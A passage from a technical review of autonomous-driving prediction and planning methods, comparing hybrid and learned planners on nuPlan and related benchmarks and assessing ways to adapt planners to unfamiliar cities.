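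Blending forecasts can also be more accurate than choosing the best single one. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026) describes a small network that weights one learned forecast and five physics-based ones, then averages their positions. If one forecast is 2 metres too far left and another 4 metres too far right, weights of two thirds and one third cancel the error. The result always lies between the candidates, which prevents wild forecasts. But averaging fails when one candidate goes straight and another turns. Multi-Predictor Fusion avoids this by keeping the forecasts separate.

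### When each signal arrives

| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Density-based evidence | With the forecast | A familiar-looking junction where people behave differently |
| Learned selector | With the forecast | A plausible forecast that is wrong |
| Next-step track record | Half a second later | A turn that has not begun |
| Error over the whole forecast | Three to eight seconds later | Nothing in that forecast, but the car has already acted on it |
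| Citywide weights | After thousands of observations | One unusual scene in an ordinary city |

Evidence and a learned selector are both available early enough to prevent a mistake, but both depend on training data and can fail together in a new city. Of the three, only a track record uses what local drivers do. After the system has observed enough left turns that follow Pittsburgh's local custom for who goes first, citywide weights could favour a predictor that expects such turns, if the system has one.

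### Selectors with more candidates

Recent systems choose among more than two models. *SceneSelect* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts scenes into five types by speed, crowding and interaction, then picks the predictor that had the lowest error on that type. Only one predictor has to run, and engineers can add another without retraining the classifier. The average improvement was 10.5%, but the tests used pedestrians and basketball players. Guo and Su's findings suggest that traffic may be harder to sort this way, because the number and speed of nearby road users hardly changed when their predictors moved between low and high error.

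*AgentMoT* (2026) trains its selector on driving quality instead of distance alone. For each training scene, three driving models each propose a three-second plan. Each plan gets a score from a replay of the recorded scene, with deductions for computing time and for distance from an expert's path. The selector thus learns how each plan would have scored. However, the other cars in the replay cannot react to the plan.

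*To Route or to Adapt?* reports the most direct test of selection in new places. Li and colleagues gave one planner four sets of specialist weights, each trained in a different area, and tested eight ways of choosing among them on three unfamiliar Japanese maps. None did better than always using the specialist from the nearest training area, and six did significantly worse. Of the seven methods tested on all three maps, the best had an average sideways offset of 15.9 metres, compared with 13.7 metres for the fixed choice.

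The schemes failed in different ways. One classifier distinguished the four training areas perfectly but assigned most scenes from the new maps to an unsuitable specialist. Another scheme favoured specialists whose repeated plans agreed with each other, which in practice meant plans in which the vehicle hardly moved. Even a perfect selector with access to the results would have reduced the offset by only 0.9 metres on the 24 test scenes and 1.3 metres on a larger set of 104.

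The same paper's nuPlan experiment showed that sideways offset is a poor measure of driving, so these figures are weak evidence about safety. They do show how little even a perfect selector can gain when all the candidates fail in the same scenes. The four specialists shared most of their network, and none of their training areas resembled the open park that produced the largest offsets. No rule-based planner was among the candidates. Sun and colleagues' switch gained more because their two predictors tended to fail in different scenes.

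## Hybrid planners and safety checks tested in simulated driving

RuleFuser's results come from open-loop tests, which do not show how a planner that combines rules and learning performs when it steers the car. Other groups have tested such planners in closed loop, mostly in nuPlan's simulator. Adding rules improves most learned planners considerably there, but on ordinary scenes the combined planners do only slightly better than a good rule-based planner alone. Almost none of the tests use a city missing from the training data.

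### The nuPlan baselines

Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver and the Intelligent Driver Model with two other basic planners, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Raster (a network that receives the scene as an image) | 0.52 | 0.46 |
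| UrbanDriver (a network that receives tracks and map lines) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

In closed loop, the Raster network is only 0.09 ahead of a planner that never steers.

The Intelligent Driver Model may lead in closed-loop tests partly because the simulated cars follow much the same formula. These cars react to the ego vehicle, but all other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, repeat their recorded movements.

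### PDM-Closed and its learned correction

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a much stronger planner, PDM-Closed, from the same formula. It tries out several plans in a short simulation and drives the best one. Each update has six steps:

1. The planner searches the map for lanes that lead to the destination and takes their centre line as its basic path.
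2. It forecasts other road users by assuming constant velocity, and it treats a red light as a stationary obstacle.
3. It generates 15 proposals by applying the Intelligent Driver Model at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the centre line and along lines 1 metre to either side.
4. It simulates four seconds of each proposal with copies of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model, because a car does not follow a planned path exactly.
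5. It scores the simulated drives. Collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving against traffic count most, followed by progress, time to collision and comfort.
6. It outputs the best proposal, or an emergency stop if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

Dauner and colleagues tested PDM-Closed on Val14, their set of 1,118 short nuPlan scenes, using a scale from 0 to 100. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92 and the plain Intelligent Driver Model scored 77. PDM-Closed's score fell to 89 without the sideways proposals, to 88 without the range of speeds, and to 86 without the forecasts.

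PDM-Closed's score of 92 is limited evidence of how well it drives. The planner never changes lanes, and its scoring step closely resembles nuPlan's own metric, so it optimises almost exactly what the benchmark measures.

The 2023 nuPlan challenge ranked planners by the average of one open-loop and two closed-loop scores, and PDM-Closed scored only 42 in open loop. For PDM-Hybrid, the researchers therefore added a small network that shifts the later part of the path:

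position at time *t* = PDM-Closed's position + learned correction, for *t* > 2 s

nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so the correction changes the plan but not the car's movement. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, and the closed-loop score stayed at 92. When the researchers let the network correct the whole path, the open-loop score reached 87 but the closed-loop score fell to 58.

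An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the challenge against 24 other teams, with an overall score of 90. The runner-up scored 87, UrbanDriver 75 and the Intelligent Driver Model 59. If PDM-Closed, which lacks the learned correction, had matched its Val14 scores of 92, 93 and 42 in the challenge, it would have averaged about 76. The learned correction was probably the reason PDM-Hybrid won, although it didn't make the car drive any better.

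Karnchanachari and colleagues concluded from the challenge that hybrid methods appear most effective. The winning planner is weak evidence for that, because it drove using only rules. The next three teams' planners are more relevant, since each refined a network's plan, for example with an optimiser or a collision check.

### Where planners stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use two harder tests, Test14-hard and interPlan, alongside Val14. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes Test14-hard as 272 scenes in which PDM did worst. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes interPlan as 80 complex out-of-distribution scenes. These scenes include crashed cars, construction zones and jaywalkers.

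The scores in the table come from Look's *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), *Mosaic*, and two papers on new learned planners, *CarPLAN* (2026) and *GRID-Planner* (2026). All are closed-loop scores with reactive traffic.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Look's best nuPlan planner | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 | – |
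| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 | 24.7 |
| GRID-Planner | Learned | 82.6 | 71.2 | – |
| CarPLAN | Learned | 84.6 | – | – |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | – | 37.0 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 90.6 | – | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by trial and error | 93.8 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Hybrid | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
| FlowDrive with post-processing | Hybrid | 93.0 | – | 44.1 |
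| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | – | 54.1 |

Rule-based refinement raised Diffusion Planner's score by about 10 points on Val14 and 13 on Test14-hard. However, the refined version beats PDM-Closed by less than 1 point on Val14. It leads by 7 points on Test14-hard, but that test consists of scenes chosen because PDM did badly in them.

Look's planner casts doubt on the idea that PDM-Closed does well only because it copies the benchmark's metric. It samples smooth curves around the route and ranks them by its own costs, although Look tuned them on 84 nuPlan training scenes. It came within 2 points of PDM-Closed on Val14 and beat it on Test14-hard.

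Learned planners can now match PDM-Closed on Val14 without rules. GIGAFLOW, which learned entirely by driving among copies of itself in simulation and used no nuPlan data, outscored every hybrid in the table except Mosaic. Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive, which learn from recorded driving, are among the planners that still trail PDM-Closed by more than 6 points.

Which planner scores higher can depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed scores 75.2 to the unrefined Diffusion Planner's 69.2 when other cars react to the ego vehicle, but 65.1 to its 76.0 when they replay their recorded movements. Replayed cars are unrealistic because they ignore the ego vehicle, and Dauner and colleagues call the reactive ones unrealistically passive because they stick to their lane centres. A human's recorded drive, replayed among the reactive cars, scores 80 on Val14, so a score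 of 92 doesn't mean that a planner drives better than a person.

*nuPlan-R*, whose more realistic traffic lowered the scores of rule-based planners, also measured how the simulated cars behave. When Diffusion Planner controlled the ego vehicle, the rate of collisions involving the ego vehicle was 2.33% for cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model and 1.45% for cars with learned behavior. The Intelligent Driver Model responds only to the vehicle in front, so its cars react late to an ego vehicle that approaches from the side.

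### Rules that depend on a network's perception

nuPlan gives every planner a correct map and nearly perfect tracks. Look also tested rule-based planners without those advantages, in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces camera images from reconstructions of real drives. UniAD, a network that drives from camera images, supplied the detected objects, forecasts and road area. Look then replaced only its learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners in turn.

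Nine of the 16 scored higher than UniAD's own planner. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, a gain of 9.8 points with a standard error of 1.4. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It had no advantage over UniAD's planner when other cars steered at the ego vehicle.

Look's results support using a network to perceive and rules to plan, but the choice of rules matters. Look's best planner in HUGSIM scored 81.6 on Val14 with replayed traffic, compared with 90.0 for its best nuPlan planner. The best nuPlan planner scored only 34.9 in HUGSIM. WA-JEPA, a fully learned system, scored 44.9 on the same HUGSIM scenes, higher than all 16 planners.

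### Checking a plan before driving it

Another way to use rules is to let a network plan and have a checker reject any plan that looks unsafe. After a rejection, the car needs a replacement plan, such as an emergency stop or a plan from another planner.

Mosaic's checker assumes other road users will keep a constant velocity and rejects a plan that would cause a collision within two seconds. If the plans from FlowDrive and PDM-Closed both pass, the system follows the one with the better score. If both fail, it brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

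The drop from 25 at-fault collisions to 16 on Val14 could suggest that two planners are safer than one. Further tests in the same paper point to the checker:

| Version | At-fault collisions | Scenes scoring zero | Val14 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no checker | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the checker | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive with the checker | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the checker | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

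The original planners had their own checks, but these worked only below 5 m/s and braked about half as hard as the stricter checker. With the stricter checker, one planner was as safe as two. The second planner helped the car avoid other failures, such as making no progress, and made emergency stops rare. At least one plan failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%.

Val14 can hardly measure further improvements in safety. The researchers inspected the 16 remaining collisions and attributed ten to the benchmark, including five scenes that begin in or just before an unavoidable crash. Two more were the other driver's fault. Only four resulted from the limits of the constant-velocity forecast or from noisy tracks.

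On interPlan, Mosaic scored 10 points higher than FlowDrive with post-processing. More than half of that gain came from scenes with medium and heavy traffic, where PDM-Closed was much better than FlowDrive and Mosaic could use its plans. Another 4 points came from scenes with crashed cars, where each planner alone scored 0 and Mosaic scored 29.8. There are only ten scenes of each type, so a few successes could account for that result.

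### Judging the scene as well as the plan

A constant-velocity check cannot detect when a planner is in a situation it can't handle. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds two learned checks to an existing planner. One tests whether the scene is familiar, and the other tests whether the plan is likely to break a safety rule. Redoubt treats a situation as safe only if it passes both.

The scene check estimates how densely the training data fills the area around the planner's encoding of the scene, much as a Posterior Network does. The plan check predicts whether the plan will cause a collision or leave the road. Real violations are too rare to train it on, so the researchers calculate a substitute from distances. They cover the car with circles of radius *r* and find the distance *d* from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle or road edge. When *d* is smaller than *r*, the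 penalties are:

- for obstacles, exp(*r* − *d*) − 1
- for road edges, *r* − *d*

If *r* is 1.5 metres and *d* is 0.5, the penalties are 1.72 and 1. In training, a plan counts as a violation if its average penalty exceeds a threshold. Redoubt also combines both checks with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

The researchers tested Redoubt with four learned planners. They trained each planner on the more common half of nuPlan's scenario types and treated the rarer half as unfamiliar. With reactive traffic, the scene check separated familiar from unfamiliar scenarios with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the best earlier method. The plan check's AUROC was 0.76 for collisions and 0.79 for leaving the road.

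These scores are better than earlier ones but too low for a car that acts on every alarm. A threshold set to catch 95% of collisions also flags 58% of collision-free drives, and one set to accept 95% of familiar scenes also accepts 61% of unfamiliar ones.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also report that the two checks together caught 90.5% of potentially unsafe situations, compared with 55% and 66% for two earlier methods. That figure excludes false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. Every unfamiliar scene also counts as unsafe, and about 11 of the 90.5 points come from unfamiliar scenes that the planner handled without a violation.

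Redoubt adds only 3 to 11 milliseconds to each plan, so it could be fast enough to run in a car. The paper proposes that an alarm should trigger a fallback or a human takeover, but the experiments measure only the alarms, so they do not show whether a fallback would have prevented the collisions.

### The case against fixed fallbacks

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, argue that fallback layers take a lot of manual engineering, do not improve with new data and limit the learned planner. To measure the effect of a fallback layer, they added one to Hydra-MDP, a network that scores 8,192 possible paths from camera and lidar data. They chose the 20 paths with the highest average scores as safe actions. When the network seemed uncertain, the system replaced its plan with the nearest safe action.

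The fallback was tested with four measures of uncertainty on NAVSIM, whose main score combines safety, progress and comfort. It reduced that score from 90.3 to between 63 and 66, depending on the measure. The share of plans without an at-fault collision rose from 98.4% to at least 99.1%, mainly because the car hardly moved. Its progress score fell from 86.5 to 13.2 or less.

Their alternative, Centaur, adjusts the network while the car is driving. It takes 100 candidate paths and sorts them into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right. The total score of each direction, divided by the overall total, gives a share *p*, and the uncertainty is the entropy of the five shares:

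*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

*H* is 0 when one direction has the entire score and 1.61 when all five are equal. Centaur calculates a small change to the network's scoring layers that would reduce *H*, averages that change over the last four frames and applies it before choosing the next path. The NAVSIM score rose to 92.6, close to human drivers' 94.8, and progress fell slightly, to 85.9.

These results are weaker evidence against fallbacks than they appear. In a separate test of failure detection, where 15.6% of cases were failures, the entropy measure detected 62.8% of them with an overall accuracy of 73.6%. This implies that it flagged about 30% of plans, and that two thirds of those had not failed. Replacing 30% of plans could not reduce progress from 86.5 to below 56, but progress fell to 8.2 when this measure triggered the fallback. Either the fallback replaced far more plans in the main test,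 or the two tests used different data. They probably used different data, because an average score of 90.3 is impossible if 15.6% of plans fail and score 0.

The 20 replacement paths were also a poor fallback because they were the same in every scene. Mosaic usually substitutes a plan that another planner made for the current scene, and Mosaic's score rose. Excessive caution therefore comes from frequent alarms and crude replacements, and a system can avoid both. In an unfamiliar city, it is useful that a fallback based on fixed rules does not depend on the same training data as the planner, although the rules' inability to learn is a fair criticism in a familiar city.

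Centaur's gain is less certain in difficult scenes and has not been shown in closed loop. On 229 hard frames, it scored 74.1 and Hydra-MDP scored 56.5, but Sima and colleagues found those frames partly by sorting the data by a leading planner's performance. In the 11 scenes that required yielding, Centaur scored 59.3, below Hydra-MDP's 71.6. NAVSIM scores one four-second plan at a time, and the researchers list closed-loop testing as future work.

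Reducing uncertainty also does not make a plan correct. Centaur strengthens whichever direction the network already prefers, and in one published example it left a confident mistake unchanged. It would not correct a planner trained in Boston that confidently keeps right in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

### Which tests hold out a city

Among these studies, only Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner in one city and tested it in others, in their Las Vegas experiment. Their planner, UrbanDriver, had no rules or fallback, so the experiment does not show whether either would have helped. Dauner and colleagues state that they did not specifically test unseen towns. Redoubt's unfamiliar scenes are rare types of situation, and interPlan's are unusual events. HUGSIM includes drives from four datasets, but Look's main scores are averages over all four.

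GIGAFLOW comes closest to a test in new cities because it used no nuPlan data in training, but its score of 93.8 is an average over all of Val14. A planner that scored 97 in three equally represented cities and 79 in the fourth would still average 92.5. An average is even less useful for predicting performance in a fifth city. For example, UrbanDriver's closed-loop score was 0.57 in Las Vegas but 0.18 in Singapore.

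Rule-based planners aren't trained on data from any city, but their designers still choose settings and manoeuvres that work on the available scenes. On interPlan, PDM-Closed scored 9 out of 100 when it had to overtake a parked vehicle, because its proposals never move more than 1 metre from the lane centre. Its score of 92 on Val14 would be a poor guide to its performance in a city where double-parked vans regularly block the lane.

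## Adapting the learned model to the new city

A fallback limits the damage when a learned model does badly in a new city, but engineers can also try to improve the model so that the car needs its fallback less often. They can train it in a simulation of the city, retrain it on local recordings, or let it adjust while the car is driving. In one simulated test, training on a map of the new city removed most failures. In another, adjusting the model during driving recovered only 10% to 36% of the lost accuracy.

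### Practising on a map of the new city

Recording human drivers in every new city is slow and expensive, but a lane map may be available before the first car arrives. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* describes NOMAD, a method that adapts a driving policy using the map. A policy here is a network that chooses each car's next small movement. In the main test, the researchers moved a policy from Boston to Singapore:

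1. They trained the policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 nuPlan scenes from Boston.
2. They placed imaginary cars on the lanes of 3,200 map sections from Singapore, with random speeds and destinations. Eight versions of each section gave 25,600 scenes.
3. They let copies of the policy control all the cars at once, an arrangement called self-play, and used reinforcement learning to improve the policy from the results.
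4. They saved versions of the policy at intervals, so that engineers could choose one.

Training took one billion steps, or 72 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor. It used no recorded paths from Singapore, but the researchers took the typical traffic density and a substitute for the missing speed limits from statistics of the recorded traffic.

The reward has only three terms. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. On its own, this reward would permit jerky or otherwise strange driving, so the researchers added a penalty for straying from the Boston policy:

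penalty = 0.08 × average of Σ π₀(*a*) ln[π₀(*a*)/π(*a*)]

Here π₀(*a*) is the probability that the Boston policy gives to action *a*, π(*a*) is the new policy's probability, and the average is over the drive. Suppose the Boston policy would keep right with probability 0.9 and keep left with probability 0.1. If the new policy reverses these probabilities, the sum is 1.76. If it instead lowers the probability of keeping right to 0.01, the sum is 3.82. The new policy can therefore differ from the Boston policy, but only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

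| Policy tested in Singapore | Reached its destination | Realism (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19% | 0.61 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.68 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD, best versions | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded human actions, rounded to fit the simulator | 88% | 0.81 |

The realism score compares speeds, distances to other vehicles and positions on the road with those of human drivers in the same city. The human actions scored only 88% for success because of the rounding, so NOMAD's higher figures don't mean it drives better than people.

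Most of the improvement came from the car staying on the road. Failed runs in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of all runs. Those with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%, and those in which the car only ran out of time fell from 20.5% to 6.5%.

### How much of the gain comes from the new map

The Boston policy reached its destination in only 56% of scenes in Boston. Its success rate was about 14 percentage points lower in Singapore, and NOMAD then raised it by 45 to 52 points. Most of the gain therefore came from improving a policy that was already weak in Boston rather than from reversing the drop caused by the change of city.

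The Singapore map still mattered. The policy improved much less in Singapore when the researchers ran self-play in Boston. But the Boston version also trained on recorded scenes instead of the more varied generated ones, so the map was not the only difference.

To test whether driving side explained the original loss, the researchers mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right. The unadapted Boston policy then succeeded in 44% of scenes, compared with 42% on the normal map. Road layout and traffic must account for most of the remaining loss. NOMAD also produced similar gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, where people drive on the same side.

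Imitation made the policy more human-like, though not more successful. A policy trained in Singapore by self-play alone reached its destination 99% of the time, but its realism stayed between 0.65 and 0.70. A policy trained first to imitate Singapore drivers in 3,200 recorded scenes, and then by self-play, did only modestly better than NOMAD.

The success rates are limited evidence of safety. A run counts as a success if the car gets within 2 metres of its destination in time, and the simulator lets a car continue after a collision, so a car could hit another and still succeed. The 0.7% is therefore not a collision rate. Traffic was also light, with a median of three vehicles per test scene, and all the Singapore scenes came from one district whose map the policy had trained on.

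Self-play cannot teach local customs, because the other cars are driven by copies of the policy rather than by Singapore drivers. When the researchers replaced the copies with recorded traffic, NOMAD's success rate fell but stayed far above the unadapted policy's. They attribute the fall partly to merges and yields that work only if the other driver cooperates.

They also acknowledge that the simulator leaves out perception errors and most vehicle dynamics, and that gaps in the map cause problems. The maps don't mark kerbside parking, so the training scenes contained few cars parked there. In one example, the policy drove so cautiously near a row of parked cars that it ran out of time.

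### Adjusting the planner while it drives

Test-time adaptation changes a network during driving, without labelled answers. Centaur, described in the previous section, does this by strengthening the direction that the planner already prefers. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* uses the car's own movement as an additional signal. At each frame, the system computes two quantities:

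- **Perception uncertainty.** For each detection probability *q*, this is −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). It is 0.69 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.06 when *q* is 0.99.
- **Position error.** This is the squared distance between the car's current position and the position that the planner expected one frame earlier.

The system then calculates a small change to the network that would reduce the sum of the two. In SparseDrive, it adjusts only 7,680 of about 86 million parameters and limits how far each can move from its recent average. It keeps the change only if the altered planner would have predicted the car's current position more accurately. The whole process adds about 18 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor.

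The table shows how this changed the results of the Boston-trained SparseDrive in the three Singapore districts mentioned earlier:

| District | Path error before | Path error after | Share of loss recovered | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 10% | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 36% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

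The path error in Boston was 0.61 metres, and the loss is the difference from that figure. Adaptation helped least in Holland Village, where the loss was greatest. In all three districts, the error after adaptation was still at least 48% higher than in Boston.

Even this partial recovery may not carry over to a self-driving car. In the nuScenes recordings, a person is driving, so the car's current position gives the planner a human demonstration of driving in Singapore, one frame late. When a car drives itself, its position results from its own plan. If it planned to keep right and did, the position error would be close to zero, and the system would have nothing to correct. Lower perception uncertainty would not necessarily help either, since a detection can have high confidence and still be wrong.

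In a closed-loop test in the Bench2Drive simulator, adaptation raised the driving scores of five planners by between 4 and 9 points out of 100. But the unfamiliar condition was heavy image noise, not a new city, and the test had only ten routes. For planners with several configurations, the paper reports the one that scored best after adaptation, which could exaggerate the gain.

The position error is useful only if the car's location is measured accurately. With another planner, UniAD, the system recovered 58% of the lost path accuracy when position readings were off by about 1 metre and heading readings by about 2 degrees. When they were off by 2 metres and 5 degrees, it recovered only 4%. Tall buildings can disrupt satellite positioning, so adapting this way could be difficult in a dense city centre.

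### Retraining on recordings from the new city

Engineers can instead record driving in the new city and retrain the planner before the car drives there by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the human driver's path as the correct answer. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) also retrains planners from camera images alone, using a second model to supply the answers.

The second model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a path from the paths in similar stored examples. It stores 7,168 examples, sorted into groups of similar manoeuvres. Each example pairs a learned description of a scene with a path from recorded driving. If a group contained just one example, and its similarity to the current scene was *k*, the calculation would be:

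predicted path = group average + *k* × (example path − group average)

uncertainty = 1 − *k*²

Suppose the example's path ends 2 metres to the left of the group average. With a similarity of 0.8, the predicted path ends 1.6 metres to the left, and the uncertainty is 0.36. With a similarity of 0.1, it ends only 0.2 metres to the left, and the uncertainty is 0.99. In an unfamiliar scene, the prediction therefore stays close to the group's average path. The full model uses 64 examples per group and accounts for how similar they are to one another.

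During adaptation, the planner learns to match these predicted paths, and uncertain ones count for less. Yasarla and colleagues also use the Gaussian process during training in the home city, to make the planner more robust before it moves. They tested small versions of SparseDrive and another camera-based planner, VAD. The table gives average path errors in metres:

| Method | Data from the new city | SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston | VAD, Boston to Singapore | VAD, Singapore to Boston |
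|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| RoCA in home training only | None | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| RoCA adaptation | Images | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Images and human paths | 0.54 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| RoCA adaptation | Images and human paths | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Adapting SparseDrive with images alone gave about half the improvement of ordinary fine-tuning in Singapore and nearly all of it in Boston. For VAD, adapting with images alone worked better than fine-tuning with human paths, but this is weak evidence that human paths are unnecessary. Fine-tuning reduced VAD's error in Singapore by only 4%, compared with 40% for SparseDrive, so the fine-tuning settings may have been poorly suited to VAD.

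Engineers may be able to process the human paths for only some of the recordings. The Gaussian process can help choose which recordings to process, because its uncertainty is highest in scenes unlike its stored examples. When Yasarla and colleagues adapted SparseDrive to Singapore with human paths for a random 5% of the training scenes, the error was 0.71 metres, no better than with images alone. Choosing the most uncertain 5% reduced the error to 0.67 metres, and choosing the most uncertain 15% reduced it to 0.56 metres.

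The collision rates mostly followed the same pattern. In the move to Singapore, RoCA lowered SparseDrive's rate from 0.17% to 0.13% using images alone, and to 0.10% when it also used human paths. All these tests were open-loop, so they do not show whether the adapted planner could recover from its own mistakes.

### Local habits and local laws

Rule-based planners can also adapt to a new city. Vasudevan and colleagues' AdaptiveDriver adjusts one using a learned model of how the surrounding traffic reacts. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* notes that this traffic model relies on the Intelligent Driver Model and that engineers must calibrate it with local recordings.

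Calibration could change whether the formula given earlier predicts braking or acceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres behind another car at the same speed. With a following time of 1.5 seconds and the other settings from the earlier example, the formula predicts that the following car will brake at about 0.5 m/s². If local drivers follow more closely, at 1 second, it predicts a slight acceleration of 0.2 m/s². A planner that wrongly expects braking might try to merge into a gap that is about to close.

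AdaptiveDriver generalised only modestly to nuPlan cities held out of its training, according to the same paper. The formula describes only how one car follows another, so calibrating it cannot teach the planner how drivers negotiate a junction.

LLaDA, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), adapts a planner to local law by using a language model to read the traffic code and correct plans that would break it. This requires no driving data and suits explicit differences in traffic rules, such as whether cars may turn at a red light. But a traffic code does not cover how to steer smoothly through a particular junction, or customs such as Pittsburgh drivers' habit of letting a left-turning car go before oncoming traffic.

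Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, store local driving habits in the map. A network compresses recorded traffic from each place into a short list of numbers. When the car arrives, the planner retrieves the list for that location and attaches it to the nearby lanes. A second network combines the list with the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles, and the planner chooses an action based on the result. The planner's parameters stay the same everywhere, so engineers can update the lists for one city without changing how the car drives in another.

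The lists clearly differ between places, but the differences may reflect congestion and speed as much as local customs. Deng and colleagues compared the lists using an index in which values above 1 mean that two places differ more than samples from the same place do. The index was 111 for two California motorways, but only 42 for one of those motorways and a set of German ones.

The researchers tested driving on a motorway, a roundabout, an unprotected left turn and a merge, all in one simulated town, and gave the other cars a different driving style at each place. A planner with separate specialist networks and four times the standard number of parameters made the most progress along its routes, but it avoided collisions in 89.7% of runs, a lower share than the planner with regional descriptions. This supports using local information, but they did not test whether that planner can interpret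 the description of a city it has never driven in.

### Predictors designed to transfer

Zong and colleagues' physics-guided causal model, published in February 2026, makes no adjustment in the new city. It tries to keep features peculiar to the home city out of the forecast from the start. Part of the design uses two equations that hold everywhere:

d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos θ and d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin θ

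A vehicle at position (*x*, *y*) moves at speed *v* in the direction it is pointing, θ. The network estimates how quickly the speed and direction change, and the equations of motion turn these estimates into initial paths. Later layers revise the paths using the map and the surrounding traffic, so the final forecast may not satisfy these equations exactly.

The network also divides its description of the map into two halves. During training, it makes one forecast with the full description and another with one half replaced by random numbers. Training penalizes any difference between the two forecasts, which discourages the network from relying on the replaced half. The other half is meant to contain features common to all cities.

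When Zong and colleagues trained predictors on Pittsburgh scenes and tested them on nuScenes, their model had a minADE of 0.90 metres, compared with 1.04 for Wayformer, the next best. But they chose to keep half the features because that split gave the best results on nuScenes, the dataset used for the test. In their comparison of splits, the error was 0.85 metres with half the features kept, 1.00 with 40% and 0.97 with 60%. Much of the lead over Wayformer may therefore depend on a setting that engineers could not have chosen without data from the new city.

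The physics-guided model's lead was also much smaller with more varied training data. When the predictors were trained on Waymo recordings and tested on nuPlan, its error was 0.72 metres and Wayformer's was 0.75. Zong and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks can learn patterns that transfer if they have enough data. In this experiment, variety probably mattered more than quantity. The Waymo sample had about 49,000 scenes, only 1.4 times as many as the Pittsburgh set, but they came from six cities instead of one.

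### The argument from scale

If varied training data makes special designs less useful, a company could record driving in so many places that few cities remain unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues' finding that predictors transfer somewhat better when trained on more varied data gives this approach some support. In 2025, Wayve, a British developer of learned driving systems, published an account of driving in 500 cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* cites this account as evidence that large models can drive without local training in cities sufficiently similar to their training data. According to the paper, engineers still need to collect human driving data where traffic patterns are distinctly different.

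Driving in 500 cities covers far more variety than any test on the four nuPlan cities, and it takes place on real roads. It is good evidence that one system can operate in many places, but the number of cities does not measure how much worse the system drives in a new one. To measure that, outsiders would need the number of human interventions per kilometre on comparable routes, in cities with and without local training data. A company also chooses its routes and which results to publish.

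Newer research, much of it in simulated driving, further supports the argument. GIGAFLOW's nuPlan score and TerraZero's results in Singapore, both described earlier, suggest that with enough varied training, a policy can learn to follow unfamiliar roads.

Learning from recorded driving seems to require more data for the same purpose. Baniodeh and colleagues' 2025 scaling analysis, as summarised in the NOMAD paper, found that accumulated errors dominated with small datasets and that imitation became robust only with much larger and more varied ones. This may explain why the policy trained on 3,200 Singapore scenes succeeded only 55% of the time in Singapore.

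Training on more recordings from other cities is less likely to help with customs that exist in only one place, such as who goes first at a Pittsburgh junction, because those recordings do not show them.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | What it needs from the new city | When adaptation happens |
|---|---|---|
| NOMAD | Lane map, speed limits and approximate traffic density | Before driving |
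| Test-time adaptation of SparseDrive | Camera images and the car's own movement | During driving |
| RoCA with images | Unlabelled recordings | Before driving |
| RoCA or fine-tuning with human paths | Human demonstrations | Before driving |
| AdaptiveDriver | Recorded paths of local traffic | Before driving, for the calibration |
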